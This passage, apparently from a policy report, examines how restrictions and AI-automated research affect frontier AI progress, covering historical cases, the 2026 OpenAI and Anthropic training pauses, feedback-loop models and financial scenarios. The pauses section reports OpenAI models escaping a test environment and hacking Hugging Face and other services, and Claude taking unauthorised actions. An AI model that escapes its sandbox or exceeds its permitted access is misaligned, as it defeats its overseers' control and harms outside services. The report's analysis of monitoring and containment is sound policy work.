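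He submitted his report in 1972, and the council published it the following year with comments from four other scientists. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill thought that factory automation had brought tangible gains and that computers had helped psychology and neurology. He was far more dismissive of AI research for its own sake.

*What is science for?* (2020), a history by Jon Agar, notes that people have seen the criticisms in Lighthill's report as a major cause of a dramatic slowdown in the field. KubeDojo's *The Lighthill Devastation*, an unsigned online history, says the usual description of the report as a death sentence is too blunt. According to this history, AI work returned to British debates about industrial funding in the early 1980s through the Alvey programme, which used the label "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS).

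This looks like the economic feedback loop in reverse. A funder loses confidence in a field and gives it less money, so the field can employ fewer researchers. They then produce fewer results that might restore the funder's confidence. The funder's expectations are enough to drive this loop, even without customers or revenue. Britain's experience fits the first part of the sequence, and the long wait for a new programme suggests that confidence was slow to return.

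But it is hard to establish what caused what. Lighthill criticised AI because he thought it had achieved too little. If he was right, research might have slowed even with the same funding, and the cuts would be partly a result of slow progress. The council may also have been looking for a reason to spend less. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society mentions that the council was worried about costs. So funding might have fallen even without his report.

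Estimating the strength of the loop is a further problem. An assessor would need yearly figures for British grants, academic posts and publications in AI, and the same figures for a country that made no such cuts. Accounts of a dramatic slowdown don't show, for example, whether a 10% cut in grants led to the loss of 2% of posts or 20%.

Britain's researchers depended on one council, while a leading AI company today can ask many investors for money. If one loses confidence, another may replace it. But if a law made them all lose confidence at once, the effect on the company would be much like the council's effect on British AI, at least until the company could pay for its research from its own revenue and reserves.

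### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Of the four cases, only the pauses of 2026 involve today's frontier developers. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's response included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

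OpenAI also interrupted some experiments. Immediately after the incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately. A significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

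One of the new safeguards could have a longer effect than the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models uses about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. If this applied to all of its research compute, which is an upper limit, the company would need 1.2 times as much compute to do the same research. If research compute triples every year, it grows that much in two months, so the safeguard would keep the company two months behind for as long as it was in place.

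A second pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, so at least some of its staff and computers kept working.

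Anthropic's first pause also followed unauthorised actions by its models (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 1 September 2026). In September its head, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

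Small-scale research continues while Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a rule that researchers must wait 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training before using it to make future models more capable. The rule exempts security and safety research.

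| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Smaller runs, other research and customer products |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Security testing with AI agents |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Small-scale research and some product releases |

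### What happened to money, releases and capability

Investors kept funding Anthropic. In a filing on 26 October, the company disclosed that it was delaying a new model by more than a month and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It still raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. Its share price rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding the company, so the rise can't show what investors thought of the delay.

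Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently suspended the general release of new ones.

Anthropic's half-year accounts cover the period from February to June, when it held back its Mythos model, but not the months of the training pauses, for which revenue figures would be most useful. Amodei later said the Mythos delay had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Revenue in the first half of the year was still about 3.5 times revenue for all of 2025. Customers could keep buying Anthropic's other models, so delaying one product did not stop growth, though revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale.

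Capability also rose quickly. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for doubts about the method, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

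*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Training therefore continued through much of the period in which both companies announced pauses. The figure of 1.9 covers a whole year, but most of that year came before the pauses. It can't show how fast the models would have improved without the pauses, and it came too early to reflect the six-week delay.

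Outsiders also have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see the actual start. It accepts that something probably did move, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

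### Why short pauses are a poor guide to a long limit

The pauses were too short for anyone to detect their effect on algorithmic progress. If efficiency normally triples every year, stopping all research on algorithms for two weeks would reduce the year's gain from 3-fold to about 2.9-fold, and stopping it for six weeks would reduce the gain to 2.6-fold. The actual pauses stopped only part of the research. The example rule, with staff growth unchanged, would reduce the gain to about 2.1-fold in each of three years. Even a drop to 2.1-fold would be hard to see in measurements as uncertain as METR's.

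Delaying a large training run can even help some other research, because a company that has already paid for the chips can use them for experiments until the run starts. Anthropic hasn't disclosed what it did with the computers it had reserved for pretraining, but it had little reason to leave them idle. The example rule also covers experiments, so it would prevent a company from using its chips this way.

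A voluntary pause also changes expectations much less than a law does. Investors and staff knew that both companies intended to resume, and each company could decide when its safeguards were good enough. A company under a three-year legal limit couldn't end it when the costs became too high. It might have to renegotiate chip contracts, and its investors would have to re-estimate its profits. The economic loop would work through these steps, which a pause of a few weeks hardly tests.

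The effect of a pause on the field depends on who else pauses. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a collective one, because that laboratory would fall behind its competitors. For the same reason, the commercial harm to a company that pauses alone can overstate the harm that a law binding everyone would cause.

An abrupt stop also harms a company more than slower growth it can plan for. Under the example rule, developers could give up their least valuable experiments. OpenAI had to interrupt work in progress and rebuild its security at the same time. The harm it described may therefore be greater, for each unit of research lost, than the harm from a gradual legal limit.

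The transfer of staff at Anthropic may have a more lasting effect than the six-week delay. If those people stay in safety work for a year or two, capability research loses some of its labour for much longer than the training run was delayed. That would be evidence of how much progress depends on the number of researchers, but only if the company published its staff numbers and progress over the same period. Some of them may also make discoveries in safety research that improve capability.

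Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risks of AI to a very low level would require many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. But Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping altogether infeasible and undesirable. The pauses show that developers can identify and stop particular kinds of work within days, as they would have to under a legal limit, but they can't settle this disagreement.

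### How far each case applies to frontier AI

| Case | Input restricted | Effect on other inputs | Whether work moved | Recovery | Relevance to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, from 2018 | Personal data | Less venture capital | Unclear, as Europe's loss may be partly another region's gain | Unknown, as the data stop in 2019 | Moderate for start-ups, low for rich developers |
| Stem cells, from 2001 | Federal money for newer cell lines | Separate staff and equipment, with new funders later | Partly, through foreign partners | After 2003 | Moderate for a national funding limit, low for a worldwide compute cap |
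| Britain, from 1973 | Public grants for AI | Probably fewer posts, by an unknown amount | Unclear | New programme in the early 1980s | Low, though it shows how a loss of confidence could spread |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Some training runs | Staff moved to safety at Anthropic, and investors kept paying | No clear evidence | OpenAI resumed within weeks, and Anthropic plans to start in January | High for how to stop work, very low for long-term effects |

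None of these restrictions limited a necessary input for all the world's leading producers over several years, so none closely matches the example rule applied worldwide. The GDPR is the best evidence that a rule on one input can reduce capital. But the companies it affected most were young and needed outside money, while OpenAI and Anthropic have large budgets and established customers, so an assessor could reasonably assume a stronger loop for start-ups than for the leaders.

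The stem cell case is the best guide to a rule that lets researchers turn to another funder or country. Under such a rule, part of the early slowdown would probably fade within the three years. A worldwide limit on research compute would close most of those routes, so the slowdown would probably last longer. The British case is consistent with a longer slowdown, but its evidence is too weak to support a numerical estimate. The 2026 pauses give no reason to change the estimated effect of a three-year rule, even though they are the most recent of the four cases and involve the same companies.

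## Adjust for AI systems that do the research

The estimates so far mostly treat research labour as something that people supply. But AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company can add this labour without hiring anyone if it has the chips to run the systems. Better models also make the next round of research more productive, so progress might keep speeding up even if a government froze the supply of chips and researchers.

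### Which restrictions gain and lose force

Limits on hiring and immigration become less effective as AI systems take over research tasks, because a company short of staff can run more agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000. But losing a few people could still matter a lot if they do work that agents can't, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

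When AI systems do the research, a limit on research compute covers the researchers as well as their experiments, which should make it more effective. It would probably still slow research mainly by limiting experiments, because the AI researchers might not use much of the allowance. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's current computing power could run enough of them to do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies employ thousands. A cap would therefore have to be very tight to make AI labour scarce.

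Several other policies don't restrict AI labour. A cap on training runs doesn't stop a company from using its existing models to do research. Slower connections between groups of chips wouldn't stop AI agents from exchanging text. Taxes on customer use and licences for public release don't affect a model that a company uses only internally, unless the law also covers internal use.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

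Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues show that if finding new ideas gets harder quickly enough, even a fully automated laboratory will make slower and slower progress. So a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an "intelligence explosion", although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it unquestionably would.

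Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if one pass around this loop returns more than the original improvement. In the form that Cunningham and colleagues use for their calibration, this requires:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

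All three terms are elasticities, and their product is the strength of the research loop. The return to research is λ/β from the Jones equation.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing models suggests that 1% more training compute adds about 0.065 points, and they assume that 1% higher algorithmic efficiency adds the same. They take the return to research to be 1, because efficiency and research inputs both seem to triple each year.

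Suppose a new model scores one point higher, and using it raises research effort by 15%. With a return of 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by about 15% too. That adds 15 × 0.065, or about one point, to the next model's score, the same as the original gain. If a one-point gain raised research effort by more than 15%, each new model would gain more than the one before.

The 9% is a rough estimate of how much each one-point gain has raised engineers' productivity. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

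Both figures could easily be wrong. The fourfold estimate comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% |
| AI makes staff 1.4–2 times as productive, as METR's survey of technical workers found | 2–4% | 15% |
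| Labour makes up only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 19% | 15% |
| The return to research is 1.9 | 9% | 8% |
| Algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |
| Research inputs rise fivefold a year | 9% | 23% |

The row on labour takes into account that engineers who work four times as fast don't produce four times as much research if their experiments still need the same compute. The return of 1.9 is the highest of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three fields of AI research; the lowest is 1.2. The last row allows for faster growth in AI labour. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

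Combining the row on labour with the return of 1.9 gives a gain of 3% per point, below the 8% threshold, so the loop is probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models have probably helped researchers more than earlier ones, so the current figure may be higher.

### How the research loop changes the example rule

When AI systems do the research, larger training runs also speed up the discovery of new methods, because they produce more capable researchers. Suppose, as before, that compute and staff each triple every year, with weights of two-thirds and one-third, and that the return to research is 1. The table shows how much the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would fall if the growth of either input halved.

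| Strength of the research loop | Compute growth halves | Staff growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 13% |
| 0.56 | 39% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 9% |

The effect of limiting compute rises only modestly, because compute already had most of the weight. The effect of limiting staff falls by about a third at a strength of 0.56. If companies also moved spending from people to agents, so that staff's weight halved, limiting compute would cut the pace of progress by 45% and limiting staff would cut it by 5%. A three-year rule would produce only part of these long-run effects. AI labour also speeds up progress before any limit applies, so the field could still move faster than it does today even after a larger percentage cut.

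The economic loop adds to the research loop, so if the research loop has a strength of 0.56, an economic loop of 0.44 would bring the total to one. A cap on research compute weakens the economic loop, because companies can no longer spend extra revenue on more chips for research. They can still use better models to find better algorithms on the chips they have.

### Capability and efficiency as separate requirements

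Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating AI labour as a single quantity. If labour were a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students could replace any leading researcher. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Efficiency here mostly means how little compute a trained model needs to run, while algorithmic efficiency concerns the compute needed to train it.

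Self-sustaining acceleration then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips supplies the same amount of labour, spread over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both have to exceed one. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses data on how long people took to complete 96 of METR's test tasks. From these data, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After excluding the growth that came from larger training runs, he gets a return of 3.45.

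He then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The estimate of how fast tasks become automatable relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

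Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, so Tadepalli suggests that regulators who want to slow frontier AI prioritize slowing efficiency gains. A 6% cut in efficiency's return would prevent self-sustaining acceleration at his central estimate, but the cut would have to be about 60% at the top of his range. It is also unclear how a regulator could make such a cut, since efficiency comes from methods that are easy to copy. The amount of compute doesn't appear in his condition, so in this model freezing compute could delay an explosion but not prevent one.

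### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Almost all the evidence on AI's share of research comes from AI companies themselves. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard way to measure AI's share of research, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

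In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour (OpenAI, 2026). An agent can run for hours without producing anything useful, so OpenAI's November figures on completed tasks are a better measure of what agents can do. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

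Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave to agents. People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

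A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff gives a rough estimate of how much coding agents help research. To keep the best agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If those two losses would reduce research effort equally, compute has a weight of about 0.59 and staff about 0.41, fairly close to the weights used above. Losing the agents would then reduce research effort by about a fifth, so having them raises it by about 23%. By comparison, making staff four times as productive would raise it by about 77%. The survey therefore suggests a much weaker research loop than the fourfold estimate does, though it may understate the agents' value if some staff imagined falling back on older ones.

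### Whether progress has sped up

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more agent activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher.

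The evidence from Anthropic points to a larger change. METR's October estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up, but its range is too wide to confirm or rule out a doubling. Even a lasting doubling wouldn't prove that the acceleration could sustain itself, because compute and staff were growing too.

OpenAI has also published scores for how well its models predict text after pretraining. According to thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, while GPT-6.2 scored much better. Pretraining has therefore improved quickly in recent models, though larger training runs may explain some of the improvement. The scores leave out post-training, which probably accounts for most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

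AI agents have improved less on real research tasks than tests would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared OpenAI's internal data with forecasts based on METR's time horizon. Between June and October, the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than forecast. Four months is a short period, but real work includes vague goals and quality standards that automatically scored tests tend to leave out, which makes research harder to automate than test scores suggest.

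### What a freeze would achieve close to the threshold

Some people argue that freezing compute would achieve little if self-sustaining acceleration were close. If it would begin in six months with inputs still growing, they expect that holding compute constant would delay it only until about a year from now, and that delaying it until ten years from now would require cutting inputs at least tenfold.

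The doubling from six months to a year follows from simple assumptions. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute triples in six months. With training compute frozen, the same rise takes a year if efficiency keeps tripling annually. But freezing compute and staff would normally slow the search for new methods. With λ and β both equal to 1, the Jones equation gives about 22 months if AI systems add nothing to research effort, 15 months at a loop strength of 0.56, and 12 months at a strength of 1. The argument therefore holds only if the loop is already almost strong enough to sustain itself. It also assumes that acceleration begins at a fixed level of effective compute.

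The tenfold figure holds if research speed is proportional to all inputs together, so that a year's work takes ten years with a tenth of the inputs. If researchers duplicate much of each other's work and λ is 0.5, the cut would have to be a hundredfold. If speed is proportional to inputs but the government cuts only compute, which has a weight of two-thirds, the cut would have to be about 32-fold.

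Smaller training runs would have the opposite effect. If runs also shrank tenfold, efficiency would have to rise 30-fold instead of threefold to reach the same effective compute, so a smaller cut might be enough. However, companies could still use post-training to keep improving the models they had already trained.

The example rule lets compute keep growing, so it would achieve even less this close to the threshold. If efficiency kept tripling, the time to reach the threshold would grow from six months to about eight. If the threshold were three years away, the rule would delay it by about nine months, or longer if slower compute growth also slowed the discovery of methods. A regulator who expects self-sustaining acceleration therefore has a strong reason to act early.

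### Why experiments could still limit progress

AI systems that do research may produce many more ideas than they can test. Suppose more efficient models let the same chips run 100 times as many of them. If labour has a weight of one-third, research effort rises about 4.6-fold. But if every useful idea needs its own large experiment, and the number of experiments stays the same, research effort doesn't rise.

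Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear that they do, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and further research might improve those predictions. Some training runs also take three months or more, though more efficient methods could shorten them.

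Some methods help more in larger training runs, which could impose another limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than is available, so capability stalls until training runs grow. But developers may have found so many methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stayed fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

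Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents' first improvements cost little, but they made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. This suggests that agents can use up the easy improvements quickly, which would produce a spurt of progress that fades. The evidence is weak because the agents' results come from a single run on one task.

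The randomised trials that Ho and Whitfill proposed could also vary how much AI labour each team gets. If extra AI labour and extra experimental compute together achieved far more than either alone, experiments would be a serious bottleneck. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Outsiders would also need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and agents, and how much new methods save at several sizes of training run. Current trends don't separate the effects of agents from those of compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but researchers were also using more agents and had more compute. A period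 when agent use kept rising while experimental compute stayed flat would be much more informative.

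## Judge whether progress would slow, stall or reverse

The example rule would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. Research compute could still grow about 1.7-fold a year, and compute has a weight of two-thirds in research effort. Research effort would therefore stop growing only if companies also lost two-thirds of their research staff every year. Even then, efficiency would keep rising, though its growth rate would fall.

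### How large a cut would cause a stall

In the Jones equation, efficiency rises as long as anyone does research. The next table sets λ and β to 1 and assumes that efficiency and research inputs were both tripling every year beforehand.

| Research inputs over three years | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Triple every year (no rule) | 27× |
| Example rule, staff growth unchanged | 13× |
| Example rule, staff growth also halved | 9× |
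| Stop growing | 4.3× |
| Fall by half at once and stay there | 2.6× |
| Halve every year | 2.4× |
| Fall by 90% at once and stay there | 1.3× |

Only the 90% cut comes close to a stall.

The equation can't produce a decline, because it assumes nobody forgets a method. In practice, efficiency could fall if companies lost unwritten know-how or trained much smaller models. Going by the MIT team's exponents, training runs a tenth of the size would cut the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design by more than half. Developers would regain that advantage as soon as they could train large models again, but they might have to rediscover lost know-how. Existing models would keep working, so the best available AI would get worse only if a government made companies withdraw it.

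### Whether the feedback loop could turn a slowdown into a decline

If the loop strength is below one, the effects of a cut settle at a finite size, but the total cut could still exceed the original growth rate. The example rule directly cuts the growth rate of efficiency by a third if staff growth stays the same. Dividing that third by one minus the loop strength gives the total cut, which reaches 100% at a loop strength of two-thirds. At 0.84, the rough figure from recent growth trends, the formula would predict falling efficiency.

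But a moderate loss of revenue wouldn't stop companies from buying all the compute the rule allows. At constant prices, research inputs would stop growing only if budgets were two-thirds below plan after one year and 96% below plan after three. The loop can make the slowdown worse, but only a financial collapse would turn it into a decline.

A small restriction wouldn't stop progress if the loop strength were above one, either. Cunningham and colleagues show that growth then speeds up as efficiency rises. Suppose each improvement is 1.2 times the previous one, and a rule cuts the first from 10% to 7%. The next two are then 8.4% and 10.1%, instead of 12% and 14.4%. The gap widens with each improvement, but progress still accelerates. To reverse progress, the initial cut would have to be larger than the entire first improvement.

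### What could make the industry contract

Debt is the most direct way for slower growth to become a contraction, because repayments stay the same when revenue is lower than expected. Suppose a data-centre company with $1 billion in annual revenue borrows $6 billion at 8% interest and must repay about $1.5 billion a year for five years. If its revenue triples, repayments take half of it. If revenue rises only 1.7-fold, they take nearly 90%, and the company may be unable to pay for electricity and staff even though it is growing quickly.

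Such lending may become very large. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) describes a plan by six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to lend $500 billion to Nvidia's customers, some of them start-ups that have struggled to finance chips and data centres. If those borrowers defaulted, creditors could sell their chips cheaply to other developers. A wave of defaults would therefore reduce future purchases more than the computing power already in use.

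Companies might also cancel data centres. A company that planned to use all of its permitted compute would increase its research compute 5.2-fold over three years. If it cancelled half of the expansion, its research compute would still grow about threefold. But it couldn't quickly replace the cancelled sites if it later needed them, because data centres take a long time to build.

A collapse of expectations would affect many companies at once. Some large technology companies own stakes in AI developers and have counted the rising value of those stakes as income. DSHR's Blog (2026) points out that they would have to report losses if the valuations fell. These losses would use up no cash, but they might make the companies less willing to invest. According to Apollo's *A slower AI payoff would be everyone's problem*, if profits came late, the largest technology companies would still have to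 meet their spending commitments while their equipment lost value. Their shares would fall and they would borrow more, which could lower their credit ratings. Apollo is one of the six firms behind the lending plan, so it has reason to study what could go wrong.

Researchers leaving the field would do less damage than these financial problems unless they took scarce knowledge with them. If staff are given a weight of one-third, losing half of them at once would reduce research effort by about 21%. That figure treats all researchers as interchangeable, and the loss could be much larger if those who left included the few people who know how to run the biggest training runs. Britain's experience after the Lighthill report suggests that a field can take years to regain its funding.

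These problems could reinforce each other, since a default lowers valuations, which reduces the pay of staff who hold shares. The example rule is less likely than a complete stop to start this sequence, because companies could still buy more research compute every year.

### Is there anything between too weak and ruinous?

Some people doubt that a moderate slowdown is possible at all. They expect a loose limit to change nothing and a tight one to break the industry. felipecalerof accepts part of this, warning that an aggressive cap might "decimate the industry" and that a generous one might have little effect until companies reached it. But the effect of a cap on progress changes gradually as the cap tightens:

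| Permitted yearly growth in research compute | Research compute after three years | Gain in efficiency over three years | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (no rule) | 27× | 27× | None |
| 2.3× | 12× | 15–18× | 6–9 months |
| 1.7× (example rule) | 5.2× | 9–13× | 12–18 months |
| 1.3× | 2.3× | 6–9× | 18–27 months |
| 1× (frozen) | 1× | 4–7× | 24–36 months |

The smaller effect in each range assumes that staff growth continues as before, and the larger one assumes that it slows as much as compute growth. The delays assume that research compute returns to its old growth rate after three years but never makes up for the lost growth. In the table, a slightly tighter cap never suddenly stops progress.

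A regulator might still find it hard to choose the right row, since it can't observe how fast compute would have grown without the rule. If investors lost interest for other reasons and research compute would have grown only 1.5-fold a year, a cap that allowed 1.7-fold growth would have no effect. If compute would have grown fivefold a year, the same cap would be much tighter than the regulator intended.

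Companies' finances could also fail suddenly, even though the effect on research is smooth. A company that can only just meet its repayments at one growth rate defaults at a slightly lower one. But companies would default at different times, because their debts and reserves differ so much.

### A model of a two-year pause

Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the financial damage. Bayesian Investor wrote it to learn how a pause would affect his own investments and how much political opposition to expect. The scenario is much harsher than the example rule. Governments become alarmed in late 2027, and an international agency drastically limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028.

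The author assumes that during the pause, AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their unrestricted rate and spending on training falls by 90%, but cheaper computing power leads customers to use existing models more. Progress resumes in 2030 at half its unrestricted rate. Without a pause, investors expect economic growth to rise to 30% a year by 2040, so the growth lost to the pause is very valuable. The author also assumes that investors price shares mostly rationally, apart from a brief overreaction, and that shares were not in a bubble before the pause.

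| | Immediate change in value | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, an index of large US companies | −27.8% | −17.6% |
| Frontier AI laboratories | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Chip companies | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Large cloud companies | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Companies outside AI | −12.0% | −0.6% |

AI revenue falls by only 2% in the first year, from $930 billion to $911 billion, then grows 33% in 2029, while the pause is still in force. But revenue in 2028 is 40% lower than it would have been without the pause, and the gap keeps widening. If revenue can grow again within a year under a pause this severe, the example rule would be unlikely to make it collapse.

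The fall in the laboratories' value could do more harm than the fall in revenue. To raise $50 billion, a company worth $2 trillion would have to sell shares worth 2.5% of its value. After a 69% fall, it would have to sell about 8%. Laboratories that needed outside money every year might have to cut their research well below what the law allowed.

The length of the pause makes little difference in the model. The S&P 500 falls 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause. The rules that follow the pause matter more, and the index falls 24.5% if they are weak and 30.3% if they are strict. The fall ranges from 18.9% to 35.9% depending on how central AI is assumed to be to the economy and how much its value is assumed to depend on new training runs. In this model, investors react mainly to slower growth over many later years, and much less to the two years of the pause.

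These are one person's assumptions, and he calls some of them fairly arbitrary. The revenue path without a pause appears to use the growth rate he assumed for compute, so it isn't independent evidence about what customers would pay. The summary also lists an "implied" loss of about $840 trillion for the AI sector, which conflicts with the same model's estimate that the whole index would immediately fall by $20 trillion, from $72 trillion. The $840 trillion is 7.5 times the present value of the lost revenue, so the program may have applied a valuation multiple to a sum that already covered many years. The sector figures do add up to the $20 trillion, and they are useful as a scenario but not as a forecast.

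### What builds up during a pause

A pause on large training runs builds up an overhang, because methods and chips keep improving while it lasts. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold. Over a six-month pause, efficiency grows by a factor of 1.73 (the square root of 3) and computing power per dollar by a factor of 1.14 (the square root of 1.3). The first run after the pause therefore gets about twice as much effective compute per dollar as the last run before it.

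Developers would have made the same gain during those six months without the pause. The pause would turn a gradual improvement into a single jump, which could be larger if developers saved their training budgets and spent them all on the first run afterward. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate on the subject, adds that a six-month pause might delay nothing, because companies may need longer than that to prepare their next big model.

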